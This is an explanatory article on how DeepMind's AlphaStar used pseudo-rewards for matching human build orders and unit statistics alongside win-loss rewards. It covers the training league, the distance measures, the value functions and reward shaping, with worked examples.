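# Human-Statistic Pseudo-Rewards in AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II Agent

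## What were AlphaStar and its training league?

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed an early version in January 2019. That October, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the finished system ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. The program learned first by imitating people and then by playing against other versions of itself, with a reward for each win. It also earned extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, for constructing much the same things, in much the same order, as a human player had in a recorded game. DeepMind added these partly because of how StarCraft II works and partly because of how AlphaStar trained.

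### The game

Competitive StarCraft II usually pits two players against each other on one map. Each plays one of three races, the human Terrans or the alien Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings, so a plan for one is of little use to another. A player begins with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both sides act continuously instead of taking turns. Players call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro", and a good player does both at once.

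Players must construct certain buildings before they can produce most units. A Protoss player who wants Void Rays, a kind of flying warship, must first build a Gateway, then a Cybernetics Core, then a Stargate. Each step takes resources and time, which are both scarce early in the game. Players must therefore choose between training more workers, which raises their income later, and training soldiers, which makes them stronger now.

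Players therefore plan their openings as build orders, the sequences in which they construct units and buildings. For AlphaStar, a build order means the first 20 units and buildings. Some build orders are gambles. In a cannon rush, a Protoss player builds Photon Cannons, which are fixed gun turrets, beside the opponent's base in the first minutes. The rush may win the game immediately if the opponent notices too late, but the attacker has to neglect the economy to attempt it.

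No opening beats all the others, and DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares the game to rock-paper-scissors for this reason. Players also choose an opening without full knowledge of what the opponent is doing, because a "fog of war" hides every part of the map that their own units and buildings cannot see. To find out what the opponent is building, a player has to send a unit to look, which is called scouting.

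A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar had to choose its type, the units to carry it out, a target, and when to look at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues estimated that there were roughly 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step.

### Two stages of training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. AlphaStar used a separate neural network as its policy for each race. The network took in everything the agent had observed and done since the start of the game, and could also take in a strategy statistic *z*, a summary of how one human played one game. It output a probability for each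 possible action.

The outcome reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the agent received it only at the end of the game. Training therefore had to judge thousands of actions by a single number, even though most of them had little to do with the result. A value function helps with this. It is a second output of the network, trained to predict from the current situation how much reward is still to come. Suppose it predicts 0.2, which means a 60% chance of winning if draws are ignored, and the agent goes on to win. The reward is 0.8 higher than predicted, so the update makes the actions taken from that point more likely, whereas a loss would have made them less likely.

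DeepMind gave the value function information about the opponent's side of the game during training, but never gave it to the policy. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

AlphaStar first learned by imitating humans, because StarCraft II is too large a game to learn realistically from scratch by trial and error. Blizzard Entertainment, the game's publisher, had released anonymised replays, and DeepMind used 971,000 of them, all by players in roughly the top 22%. The network was trained to predict what the human would do next at each moment of a replay. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. In Protoss-against-Protoss games, this raised its win rate against the built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96%. The resulting network, called the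 supervised policy, was already better than 84% of ranked humans.

The second stage was 44 days of reinforcement learning. Every agent started as a copy of the supervised policy. Throughout this stage, a KL penalty in the training loss kept the agents close to human play. The penalty grew as an agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised policy.

### The league

Self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself, had worked for chess and Go. In StarCraft II it runs into a rock-paper-scissors problem, because an agent that has learned to beat its current self may forget how to beat earlier versions, and training can cycle through the same strategies. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against a uniform mixture of all its past versions. A second DeepMind post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), reports that even this did not produce strong agents.

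DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of agents that played against one another. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later reconstruction of the method, traces the name to the leagues into which Blizzard divides its online ladder. Each learning agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the population. These copies kept playing but no longer learned. Twelve agents were learning at a time, and by the end they had produced almost 900 frozen copies.

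A central program kept a payoff matrix, the table of estimated win rates between all pairs of players, and used it to decide who should play whom. The rule was prioritised fictitious self-play, or PFSP. If *x* is the learning agent's win rate against some frozen player, that player receives the weight

(1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>

and the chance of meeting it is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Take three frozen players, against whom the agent wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games. With *p* = 1 the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the agent meets the three in about 7%, 36% and 57% of games. With *p* = 2 the hardest opponent's share rises to 71% and the easiest one's falls to about 1%. A player the agent always beats has weight zero and drops out.

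This weighting is meant to stop an agent from relying on a high average win rate. Under a uniform mixture, a rare but deadly counter-strategy makes up a tiny fraction of the games, so an agent can keep losing to it with little effect on its average. Under PFSP, the agent keeps facing that strategy until it can handle it. The drawback is that a beginner may face only opponents that beat it easily, and it learns little from losing every time. For agents in that position, DeepMind instead used the weight *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest for opponents of about equal strength. In the example above, an agent with this weight would play half its games against the middle player.

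The twelve learning agents had three different roles.

| Role | Number | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Return to the supervised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players, by PFSP; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents, current or frozen | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
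| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All frozen players, by PFSP | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind tested against humans, and it meant them to be strong against every opponent. The exploiters were there to improve the main agents. In its October post, DeepMind compares them to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking that player's flaws, without caring about beating anyone else. A main exploiter looked for a weakness in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looked for a strategy that no agent in the league could counter. Neither had to be good in general, and the resets repeatedly returned them to human-like play to look for a different weakness.

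The payoff matrix shows that the worry about going in circles was justified. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in at least 70% of games. They counted around 200 cycles among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so most of the circularity involved the exploiters, whose job was to find odd strategies.

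### Ratings and the 2019 result

Two rating systems recur in the evidence on AlphaStar. Both give each player a number based on wins and losses, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win.

DeepMind rated agents in its experiments using Elo, a system from chess whose zero point is arbitrary. For the league's training curves, the team set the rating of the built-in elite opponent to 0. In the ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, a program that never acts was rated 0 and the elite opponent 603. Ratings from the two scales therefore cannot be compared directly.

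The order of the Elo ratings is clear, but the gaps between them are only a rough guide to win rates. Vinyals and colleagues give a logistic formula under which a 400-point lead means winning 73% of games. They also give an approximation based on the normal curve, which they present as equivalent, but under it the same lead means winning 84%. The usual chess formula would give 91%.

One of these ablations tested the league on a single map, with only Protoss agents and a shorter training run. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By either printed formula, the agent from the full league should beat the one trained without exploiters in between two-thirds and three-quarters of games. The exploiters therefore improved the main agents, at least in this reduced setting.

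Blizzard uses Match Making Rating (MMR) to place human players on the public ladder, which runs from Bronze to Grandmaster, and to pair them with opponents of similar strength. Under Blizzard's model, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 64% of games. Because AlphaStar's final version played from several accounts at once, DeepMind used that model to calculate its rating from the game results. To check the method, the team applied it to 200 games by the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch and got 6,334, compared with Blizzard's average of 6,336.

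In its first public matches, in December 2018, an early AlphaStar beat Wünsch and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. That version played only Protoss on one map, and it could see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. The 2019 version had to use a camera, as humans do, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.

DeepMind tested that version anonymously on Blizzard's European ladder, against players who had agreed to take part. It played without any *z* to follow. The final agents reached 6,275 MMR as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ratings fall in Grandmaster, the top league, and their average placed AlphaStar above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server. Each race played 30 games at this stage, of which Protoss won 25 and Terran and Zerg won 18 each. A rating based on 30 games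 is somewhat uncertain, but the three together leave little doubt about AlphaStar's general level.

AlphaStar did not play at the level of a world champion, as Dave Churchill, who studies StarCraft programs at Memorial University of Newfoundland, pointed out in a news report of the time, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. He thought it remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. The ladder test could not settle whether he was right. As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they could not study the program and prepare a strategy against it.

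AlphaStar's result is now seven years old, and recent work on the game often takes a different approach. In September 2026, *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had written StarCraft II programs that beat every built-in opponent. The best program won all 16 test games against the strongest of these opponents, which cheats, but none of the opponents was human.

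## What exactly were agents rewarded for matching?

In the final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind based the pseudo-rewards on a comparison between what the agent built in its own game and what a human had built in a replay. The targets came from the strategy statistic *z*. The version DeepMind showed in January 2019 used a different scheme. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019), a set of study notes on the system, lists a separate reward function for each agent, which could favour certain types of unit.

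### From a replay to *z*

DeepMind extracted a *z* for each player in each replay. Each *z* combined the player's 20-item build order with cumulative statistics, a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game. An effect is something temporary, such as a psionic storm, which damages everything in a small area for a few seconds. An upgrade is a lasting improvement that a player gets from research.

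The build order describes the opening in some detail, while the cumulative statistics give a rough picture of the whole game. If a Protoss player opens with ground soldiers and adds a fleet of warships ten minutes later, the warships appear only in the cumulative statistics.

Before each training game, AlphaStar drew a *z* at random from the human data. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on a small-scale reproduction, adds that the replay the *z* came from had to match the game's race and map. The map could matter because an opening that works when the two bases are close together may fail on a larger map.

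### How the network used it

The network received *z* at every step of the game, together with its current observation. David Choi, one of AlphaStar's developers at DeepMind, wrote in a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo that *z* could be seen as part of the agent's first observation. In other words, the agent received its target at the start of the game and kept it until the end.

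Yekun's notes on the network list build orders among the "scalar" inputs, which also include the player's resources and upgrades. The network processed scalar inputs separately from the map and the list of units. It also used some of them as a gate on the choice of action type. A gate is a set of multipliers that strengthens some signals and weakens others, so these inputs could directly influence whether the agent chose to construct a building or to attack, for example.

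The value function also received *z*, which it needed because future reward depends on the target. The value function should predict more pseudo-reward for an agent that has just built a Stargate if the agent's *z* calls for one than if it does not.

The network first learned to use *z* during imitation training, before there were any pseudo-rewards. It was trained to predict a player's actions, and its input included the *z* from that player's game. Since *z* summarises the entire game, it contained information about part of what the player would do later. For example, a Protoss player who has just finished a Cybernetics Core can build several different buildings next. If the build order in *z* lists a Stargate next, the network can predict the player's next building much more reliably. The network learned to treat *z* as a plan by training on many such cases.

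DeepMind set *z* to zero 10% of the time in this stage, so the network also had to learn to predict human actions without a plan. This later allowed the agent to play without *z*, including on the public ladder. Tencent's *TStarBot-X* found that a single network could play with or without *z*. After imitation training, its agent won 90% of games against the built-in elite opponent, whether *z* was zero or drawn from a collection of 174 human examples.

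During reinforcement learning, DeepMind again trained agents both with and without a *z* to follow. According to *TStarBot-X*, only the main agents used *z*. An agent given a *z* could earn pseudo-rewards for following it, but each type of pseudo-reward was active only 25% of the time.

### Comparing build orders

DeepMind measured the difference between the target build order and the agent's own using edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other.

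This Protoss example has six items instead of 20 and leaves out the minor buildings. An Assimilator is a building that collects gas, one of the game's two resources.

- Target: Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Stargate, Void Ray, Void Ray
- Executed: Gateway, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Stargate, Void Ray

The agent built an extra Gateway and had produced only one Void Ray by its sixth item. Deleting the extra Gateway and adding a Void Ray at the end turns the executed list into the target. A single change wouldn't be enough, because the lists are equally long, so it would have to be a substitution, and they differ in more than one place. The edit distance is therefore 2.

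For longer lists, a computer finds the distance by solving smaller versions of the same problem. Let D(*i*, *j*) be the edit distance between the first *i* items of the target and the first *j* items of the executed list. If one of the lists is empty, the distance is the length of the other:

D(*i*, 0) = *i* and D(0, *j*) = *j*

Otherwise the computer looks at the last item of each shortened list. If the two items are the same, they cost nothing:

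D(*i*, *j*) = D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)

If they differ, it takes the cheapest way of repairing the difference and adds 1:

D(*i*, *j*) = 1 + min{ D(*i* − 1, *j*), D(*i*, *j* − 1), D(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) }

The three terms in the brackets correspond to inserting the missing target item, deleting the extra executed item, and substituting one for the other. Filling in a table row by row gives every value. In the table below, each row adds the next target item and each column adds the next executed item.

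| Target ↓ / Executed → | (none) | Gateway | Assimilator | Gateway | Cybernetics Core | Stargate | Void Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Assimilator | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cybernetics Core | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Stargate | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Void Ray | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Void Ray | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

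The bottom right corner holds the distance between the complete lists, which is 2.

A simpler method would compare the lists position by position. Here it would find three mismatches, in the third, fourth and fifth places, even though the agent built a Cybernetics Core and then a Stargate, as the target required. These two buildings count as errors only because the extra Gateway pushed them back one place. The problem grows with the length of the list. In a build order of 20 items, one extra building in third place could produce as many as 18 mismatches, even if the agent did everything else correctly. The edit distance would still be 2, one for the extra building and one for the last target item, which no longer fits into the first 20.

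Edit distance suits build orders because it is small for small departures from the plan but still depends on the order of the items. If an agent swaps two neighbouring items, the distance is 2, whereas a count of what it built would be the same.

However, the measure does not account for what the items do. Replacing a Void Ray adds 1 to the distance whether the replacement is a similar warship or a worker. Skipping a building that the whole strategy depends on adds no more, at least directly, than skipping a minor one. The game's rules partly make up for this, since an agent that never builds a Stargate cannot produce the Void Rays that come after it and will miss those items too.

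### Comparing what appeared in the game

The cumulative statistics don't record order, so DeepMind compared them by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. Yekun includes a short program that counts the mismatches and reports an error if the lengths are unequal. The lengths always match here because each position stands for one particular unit, building, effect or upgrade.

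Here is an example with five entries, where 1 means something appeared during the game and 0 means it did not. A Colossus is a large walking machine, and Warp Gate is an upgrade that lets players produce soldiers faster.

| Entry | Human replay | Agent's game | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | 1 | 1 | No |
| Void Ray | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Colossus | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Psionic storm | 0 | 0 | No |
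| Warp Gate | 1 | 1 | No |

The Hamming distance is 2 because the agent failed to produce one item that the human produced, and produced one that the human did not. Both mismatches count equally, so the agent could not get a perfect score by building one of everything.

Accounts differ on what these lists contained. Vinyals and colleagues describe a record of everything present during the game, so a Void Ray that the enemy shoots down stays on the list. Liu instead describes the units and buildings that the player currently owns. On that reading, losing the only Void Ray would change its entry back to 0, and the agent's reward would depend partly on how well it fought. The first description is the better guide because it is DeepMind's own, and its term "cumulative" fits a list to which things are only added.

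*TStarBot-X* uses Manhattan distance instead of AlphaStar's distance. Manhattan distance adds up the sizes of the differences, and it is applied separately to units, effects and upgrades. For lists of zeros and ones, the two distances are equal because every mismatch has size 1. In the example above, both are 2.

The choice of distance would matter if the lists held unit counts. Suppose the human made four Zealots, a basic Protoss soldier, and the agent made one. The Hamming distance is 1, because one entry differs, while the Manhattan distance is 3. If the agent then makes a second and a third Zealot, the Manhattan distance falls each time, but the Hamming distance stays at 1 until the agent has exactly four. *TStarBot-X* describes its list as showing which units appeared in the replay, which suggests that the entries are zeros and ones. If so, the two distances are equal, and both systems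 measured the same thing.

### When did agents receive the reward?

Using a distance as a reward requires choosing when to measure it and how to turn it into a number that is higher for better play. Vinyals and colleagues give the two distances in their paper, but no formula for this step.

DeepMind also published pseudocode, a readable outline of the training program. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small reconstruction based on this pseudocode. In the reconstruction, the training program computes the pseudo-rewards from trajectories, or recorded stretches of play. The paper does not give a distance formula either.

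Liu, that reconstruction's lead author, is more specific in the later critique. By this account, the human replay runs alongside the agent's game, and at every step where the agent's statistics differ from the human's at the same moment, the agent receives a negative reward based on the difference.

*TStarBot-X* also measured distances during the game, but it compared the agent's "immediate" build order, meaning what the agent had built so far, with the complete one stored in *z*. Even an agent that follows the stored build order perfectly therefore starts at the maximum distance, which falls toward zero as it builds.

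With a fixed target of this kind, there are two natural ways to pay the agent. If *d*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distance at step *t*, the reward could be a penalty equal to the current distance:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = −*d*<sub>*t*</sub>

Or it could be the change since the previous step:

*r*<sub>*t*</sub> = *d*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − *d*<sub>*t*</sub>

The build order from the earlier example shows how much these choices matter. The next table tracks the agent item by item. The values in the last column apply if the human and the agent complete their items at the same pace.

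| Item the agent completes | Distance to the whole target | Reward for the change | Distance to the replay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| Assimilator | 4 | +1 | 0 |
| Gateway (extra) | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cybernetics Core | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Stargate | 3 | +1 | 2 |
| Void Ray | 2 | +1 | 2 |

If the agent is rewarded for changes in distance, it receives 4 points in total, compared with 6 for a perfect match. The total is always the starting distance minus the final distance, here 6 − 2, because the intermediate distances cancel out. It doesn't depend on how long the agent took. The agent loses no points when it builds the extra Gateway, but it then receives none for the Cybernetics Core that follows.

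Under Liu's account, an agent that matches the plan perfectly never receives a penalty. If it builds an extra Gateway, the Gateway stays on the list even after the agent returns to the plan, so the agent is penalized at every later step at which the program makes the comparison. An early mistake therefore leads to a larger total penalty than a late one. A designer would also have to scale the penalty carefully, because a game has thousands of steps and the outcome reward is never larger than 1.

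Comparing the agent with the replay at the same moment also makes the reward depend on the human's speed. Suppose the human finishes a Stargate after three minutes, and the agent, following the same build order exactly, finishes its own 20 seconds later. For those 20 seconds the agent's list is one item short, so it receives a penalty. A reward for the change in distance to a fixed target would not penalize the delay.

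Both reconstructions compare the records during play instead of waiting for the result, so AlphaStar probably did too. But neither team had DeepMind's training code, and they disagree about whether the agent had to match the human's whole build order or only the part completed by the same point in the game. It is therefore unclear how strongly AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards encouraged agents to keep up with the human as well as build the same things.

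### What *z* leaves out

For human players, a build order is a strategy as well as a list. Liquipedia's *Build order*, a page from a players' encyclopedia for the original StarCraft, describes a build as an early strategy designed to optimise economy and timing, which may prepare for an attack at a particular moment. Zerg builds there also list how many units the player should have by the time the player has enough resources for each building.

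AlphaStar's version keeps some of this, since it shows how many items came before each building, but it contains no times and stops after 20 items. In Liu's example, a timing attack, a player strikes when the opponent is weakest, perhaps while the opponent is spending money on a new base. The statistic can show which soldiers the attacker had, but not when the attack happened.

The cumulative statistics also don't record quantities. One Void Ray and fifteen Void Rays both appear as a 1, even though one may be a scout and fifteen are an army. Only the build order records repeated units, and it covers just the opening.

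It is less clear how much information *z* contained about where things were built. Location can define a strategy, since Photon Cannons are a cannon rush when built beside the opponent's base but a defence when built at home. In *TStarBot-X*, the build order given to the network includes each item's coordinates, but the build-order reward is described only as an edit distance between the two sequences. The network could therefore use the coordinates to interpret the plan even if the agent earned no reward for building in the right place.

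Nothing in *z* describes how the human controlled an army. Two players with the same units can get very different results from a battle, depending on how well they choose targets and whether they retreat damaged units. AlphaStar had to learn these skills from imitating humans and from winning and losing games.

The statistic also omits the reasons for the human's choices, because it covers only one side of the game. Suppose a Zerg player sees the opponent making Mutalisks, which fly, and responds with Hydralisks, which are good at shooting them down. The player's *z* will include the Hydralisks but not the Mutalisks. An agent given this *z* will earn pseudo-reward for making Hydralisks even if its opponent has no flying units. To win, it may have to give up some of that reward and respond to its actual opponent.

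These limits follow from what DeepMind chose to measure. Vinyals and colleagues think the general idea of guiding exploration with such a variable applies beyond StarCraft, but they acknowledge that choosing these statistics "required domain knowledge". Someone had to know that openings and unit types distinguish StarCraft strategies. Liu criticizes AlphaStar's method as less general because the statistics may matter much less in other domains.

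Choi's thesis contrasts AlphaStar with OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2 using hand-crafted intermediate rewards. The contrast is fair in that DeepMind did not decide how much a Stargate or a Void Ray was worth, because each replay supplied its own target. But people chose what to compare and which distance measures to use, so the pseudo-rewards were partly hand-crafted too. To use the method in another game, a designer would need a large collection of human games and a similarly compact way to describe the strategies in them.

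## How were the pseudo-rewards combined with winning and losing?

DeepMind gave the outcome reward and each pseudo-reward a separate value function and loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The program then multiplied each loss by a weight and added the results.

### Switching the rewards on and off

The outcome reward counted in every game, but Vinyals and colleagues report that each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. An inactive pseudo-reward was zero, however closely the agent followed *z*. The program presumably selected the active types once per game, since it also selected a new *z* for each game.

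The article doesn't say how many types there were. It names one distance for build orders and another for cumulative statistics, but the program could have split the statistics into several rewards. *TStarBot-X*, which follows AlphaStar's reward configuration, has four types: build order, units, effects and upgrades. If AlphaStar had the same four and drew each one independently, the share of games with no active pseudo-reward was

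0.75<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.316

or about 32%. With only two types, it would have been 0.75<sup>2</sup>, or about 56%.

Neither source says that the draws were independent, and independence matters as much as the number of types. The next table compares three schemes in which each of four types is active in 25% of games.

| Active types in a game | Separate draw for each type | One draw for all four | Exactly one type per game |
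|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 75% | 0% |
| 1 | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 25% | 0% |

Separate draws are the simplest reading of the article, but DeepMind also trained agents in some games without any *z*, and an agent with no target cannot earn a reward for matching it. If 10% of games had no *z*, as in imitation training, and the separate draws applied only to the rest, about 38% of games would have had no pseudo-rewards. The article doesn't give the share of games without *z* in reinforcement learning, so 32% is only a reasonable estimate.

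### Why each reward had its own value function

Choi's thesis gives the basic rule by which a value function guides the policy. After each action, the program adjusts the network in the direction

(*R*<sub>*t*</sub> − *V*<sub>*t*</sub>) ∇ log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *R*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward the agent went on to collect, *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward the value function predicted, and ∇ log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the change to the network that makes the chosen action more likely.

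A single value function for all the rewards would make inaccurate predictions if some rewards were active only in some games. Suppose an agent typically earns 0.4 for its build order in the quarter of games where that reward is active, and nothing in the rest. A value function without information about which rewards are active will predict the average, 0.1. In active games the agent then collects 0.3 more than predicted, so the update makes all its actions more likely, including ones unrelated to the build order, such as retreating from a battle. In the other games it collects 0.1 less than predicted, so the update makes the same actions less likely. These errors cancel over many games, but the noise they add slows learning.

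With separate value functions, the outcome predictions are free of this noise, and a prediction of 0.2 still means a 60% chance of winning. But the value function for the build order still has the same problem, unless training skips the games in which its reward is off or it receives a signal that the reward is off. It's unclear from the article whether DeepMind did either.

Separate value functions also help when rewards differ in size. In their small reconstruction of AlphaStar, Liu and colleagues pass the value network's raw output *b* through the formula

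(2/π) arctan(π*b*/2)

which keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. This suits the outcome reward, which has the same range. A build-order reward worth up to 20 points would not fit unless the designer scaled it down first.

Other StarCraft II agents have used the same arrangement. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes one that earned the usual +1, 0 or −1 for the result, plus 0.00001 per unit of minerals and 0.00003 per unit of vespene gas it collected. The network predicted each component separately and added up the predictions. The coefficients were small to keep the result dominant. An agent that gathered 10,000 minerals and 3,000 gas would earn 0.19 for them, while the rewards for winning and losing differed by 2.

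### V-trace, TD(λ) and UPGO

DeepMind used three methods to turn rewards into updates. V-trace and UPGO train the policy, while TD(λ) trains the value functions.

V-trace adjusts for learning from games played by a slightly older policy. This was always the case, because the machines that played the games fetched a new copy of the network every ten seconds and the learning program used each stretch of play twice. V-trace multiplies each update by the current policy's probability of taking the action divided by the older policy's probability, up to a cap. If the probability has fallen from 10% to 5%, the update counts half as much. If it has risen from 10% to 20%, the ratio is 2, which a cap of 1 would reduce to 1.

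V-trace also multiplies these ratios together along a sequence of actions. Ten ratios of 0.8 multiply to about 0.11, so a later reward has little influence on an earlier action. This is a serious problem in StarCraft II, where every action has many parts and the two policies rarely agree on all of them. DeepMind reduced the problem by treating the action type, the delay before the next action and the remaining parts as independent, and updating them separately.

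Temporal-difference learning, or TD(λ), moves each prediction toward a mixture of later predictions and the rewards that followed. The mixture depends on λ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the target is the next reward plus the next prediction, and at 1 it is all the reward the agent collected from then until the end of the game. DeepMind did not correct these updates for the fact that an older version of the policy had played the games, which made the predictions slightly biased but less noisy.

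UPGO, the "upgoing policy update", was new in AlphaStar. It lets an agent learn from a good decision even if a later mistake costs it the game. Its target *G*<sub>*t*</sub> depends on whether the next action was at least as good as the value function predicted:

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *G*<sub>*t*+1</sub> if it was

*G*<sub>*t*</sub> = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + *V*<sub>*t*+1</sub> if it was not

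Suppose the value function predicts 0.2, and a well-timed attack raises the prediction to 0.6. The agent then blunders, the prediction falls to −0.4, and the agent loses. UPGO evaluates the attack using the prediction of 0.6 from before the blunder, so the attack scores 0.4 better than predicted and becomes more likely. If UPGO used the final result of −1, the attack would look like a mistake.

In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with V-trace alone won 49% of their games on average. Adding TD(λ) raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO as well raised it to 82%.

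UPGO probably used only the outcome reward, although neither the AlphaStar article nor the reconstruction states this outright. Vinyals and colleagues write the formula with a single value function and the symbol *r*<sub>*t*</sub>, which they use elsewhere for the win-loss reward. Liu and colleagues mention pseudo-rewards when they describe the V-trace and TD(λ) losses, but not when they describe UPGO. However, the article's summary of the total loss says that the policy losses cover both the outcome and the pseudo-rewards, with no exception for UPGO. If UPGO did leave out the pseudo-rewards, it strengthened the agents' incentive to win.

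### Adding up the losses

Vinyals and colleagues describe the total loss in words, as a weighted sum. On the reading that UPGO used only the outcome, it can be written as

*L* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (*w*<sub>*k*</sub> *L*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>policy</sup> + *v*<sub>*k*</sub> *L*<sub>*k*</sub><sup>value</sup>) + *u* *L*<sup>UPGO</sup> + *c* *L*<sup>KL</sup> + *e* *L*<sup>entropy</sup>

The sum over *k* covers the outcome reward and every type of pseudo-reward, each with a V-trace loss for the policy and a TD(λ) loss for the value function. The KL term penalises moving away from the supervised policy. The entropy term favours spreading probability over several actions, so that the agent does not settle on one too early. *w*, *v*, *u*, *c* and *e* are the weights.

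Neither the AlphaStar article nor the mini-AlphaStar paper gives the weights. DeepMind put its hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, in a supplementary file. Without the weights, readers cannot tell from the article how many points of pseudo-reward were worth as much as a win.

The policy weights *w*<sub>*k*</sub> matter most for this comparison. Under the basic rule in Choi's thesis, adding the separate policy updates gives

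(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*R*<sub>*k*</sub> − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*V*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∇ log π(*a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

This is the update for an agent with one combined reward, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*R*<sub>*k*</sub>, so although separate value functions make learning less noisy, they don't stop an agent from giving up wins to earn pseudo-rewards.

### Does the extra reward change which play is best?

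In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out when an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In their method, potential-based reward shaping, a designer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state of the game. The agent then receives an extra reward for each change in potential:

*F*<sub>*t*</sub> = γΦ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the extra reward for a whole game is the final potential minus the starting one. The method fixes the final potential at zero and the agent cannot influence the starting one, so every way of playing earns the same extra total. The best policy without the extra reward is therefore still the best with it. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward can guarantee this in every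 problem.

A reward for each fall in the distance *D* to a fixed target looks very similar, with −*D* as the potential. An undiscounted game pays

*D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*<sub>*T*</sub>

in total, the starting distance minus the final one. But *D*<sub>*T*</sub> depends on how the agent plays, so the final potential is not fixed and the guarantee fails. In the earlier example with six items, an agent that finished at a distance of 2 earned 4 points, while a perfect match would have earned 6.

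A designer could restore the guarantee by giving the agent a reward of *D*<sub>*T*</sub> when the game ends. The imperfect agent would then receive 4 + 2 = 6 points, the same as the perfect one. Agents would still get early feedback about their build orders, but over a whole game they would earn no extra reward for following *z*. DeepMind wanted the main agents to follow *z*, so a reward that left the best policy unchanged would not have served that purpose.

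The guarantee also fails if AlphaStar instead received a penalty at each step, as Liu's critique describes, because those penalties don't cancel.

Two earlier StarCraft II projects show how an extra reward can steer an agent away from winning. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that rewarding only wins and losses slowed training. Its agent was instead rewarded for each change in its supply lead over the opponent. Supply measures the size of a player's forces, and the changes add up to the lead at the end of the game. A player with a large lead usually wins, but an agent that wins by destroying the enemy's buildings with a small force will earn less than one that first wipes out the enemy's army.

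*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes an agent that received Blizzard's built-in game score as its reward. Against an easy opponent, it sometimes ignored a chance to attack the enemy base and so missed its best opportunity to win. Leaving out the extra reward also had a drawback, since an agent rewarded only for the result did relatively poorly against a much harder opponent. AlphaStar ran less risk of neglecting a win than the agents in either project because it always received the outcome reward as well.

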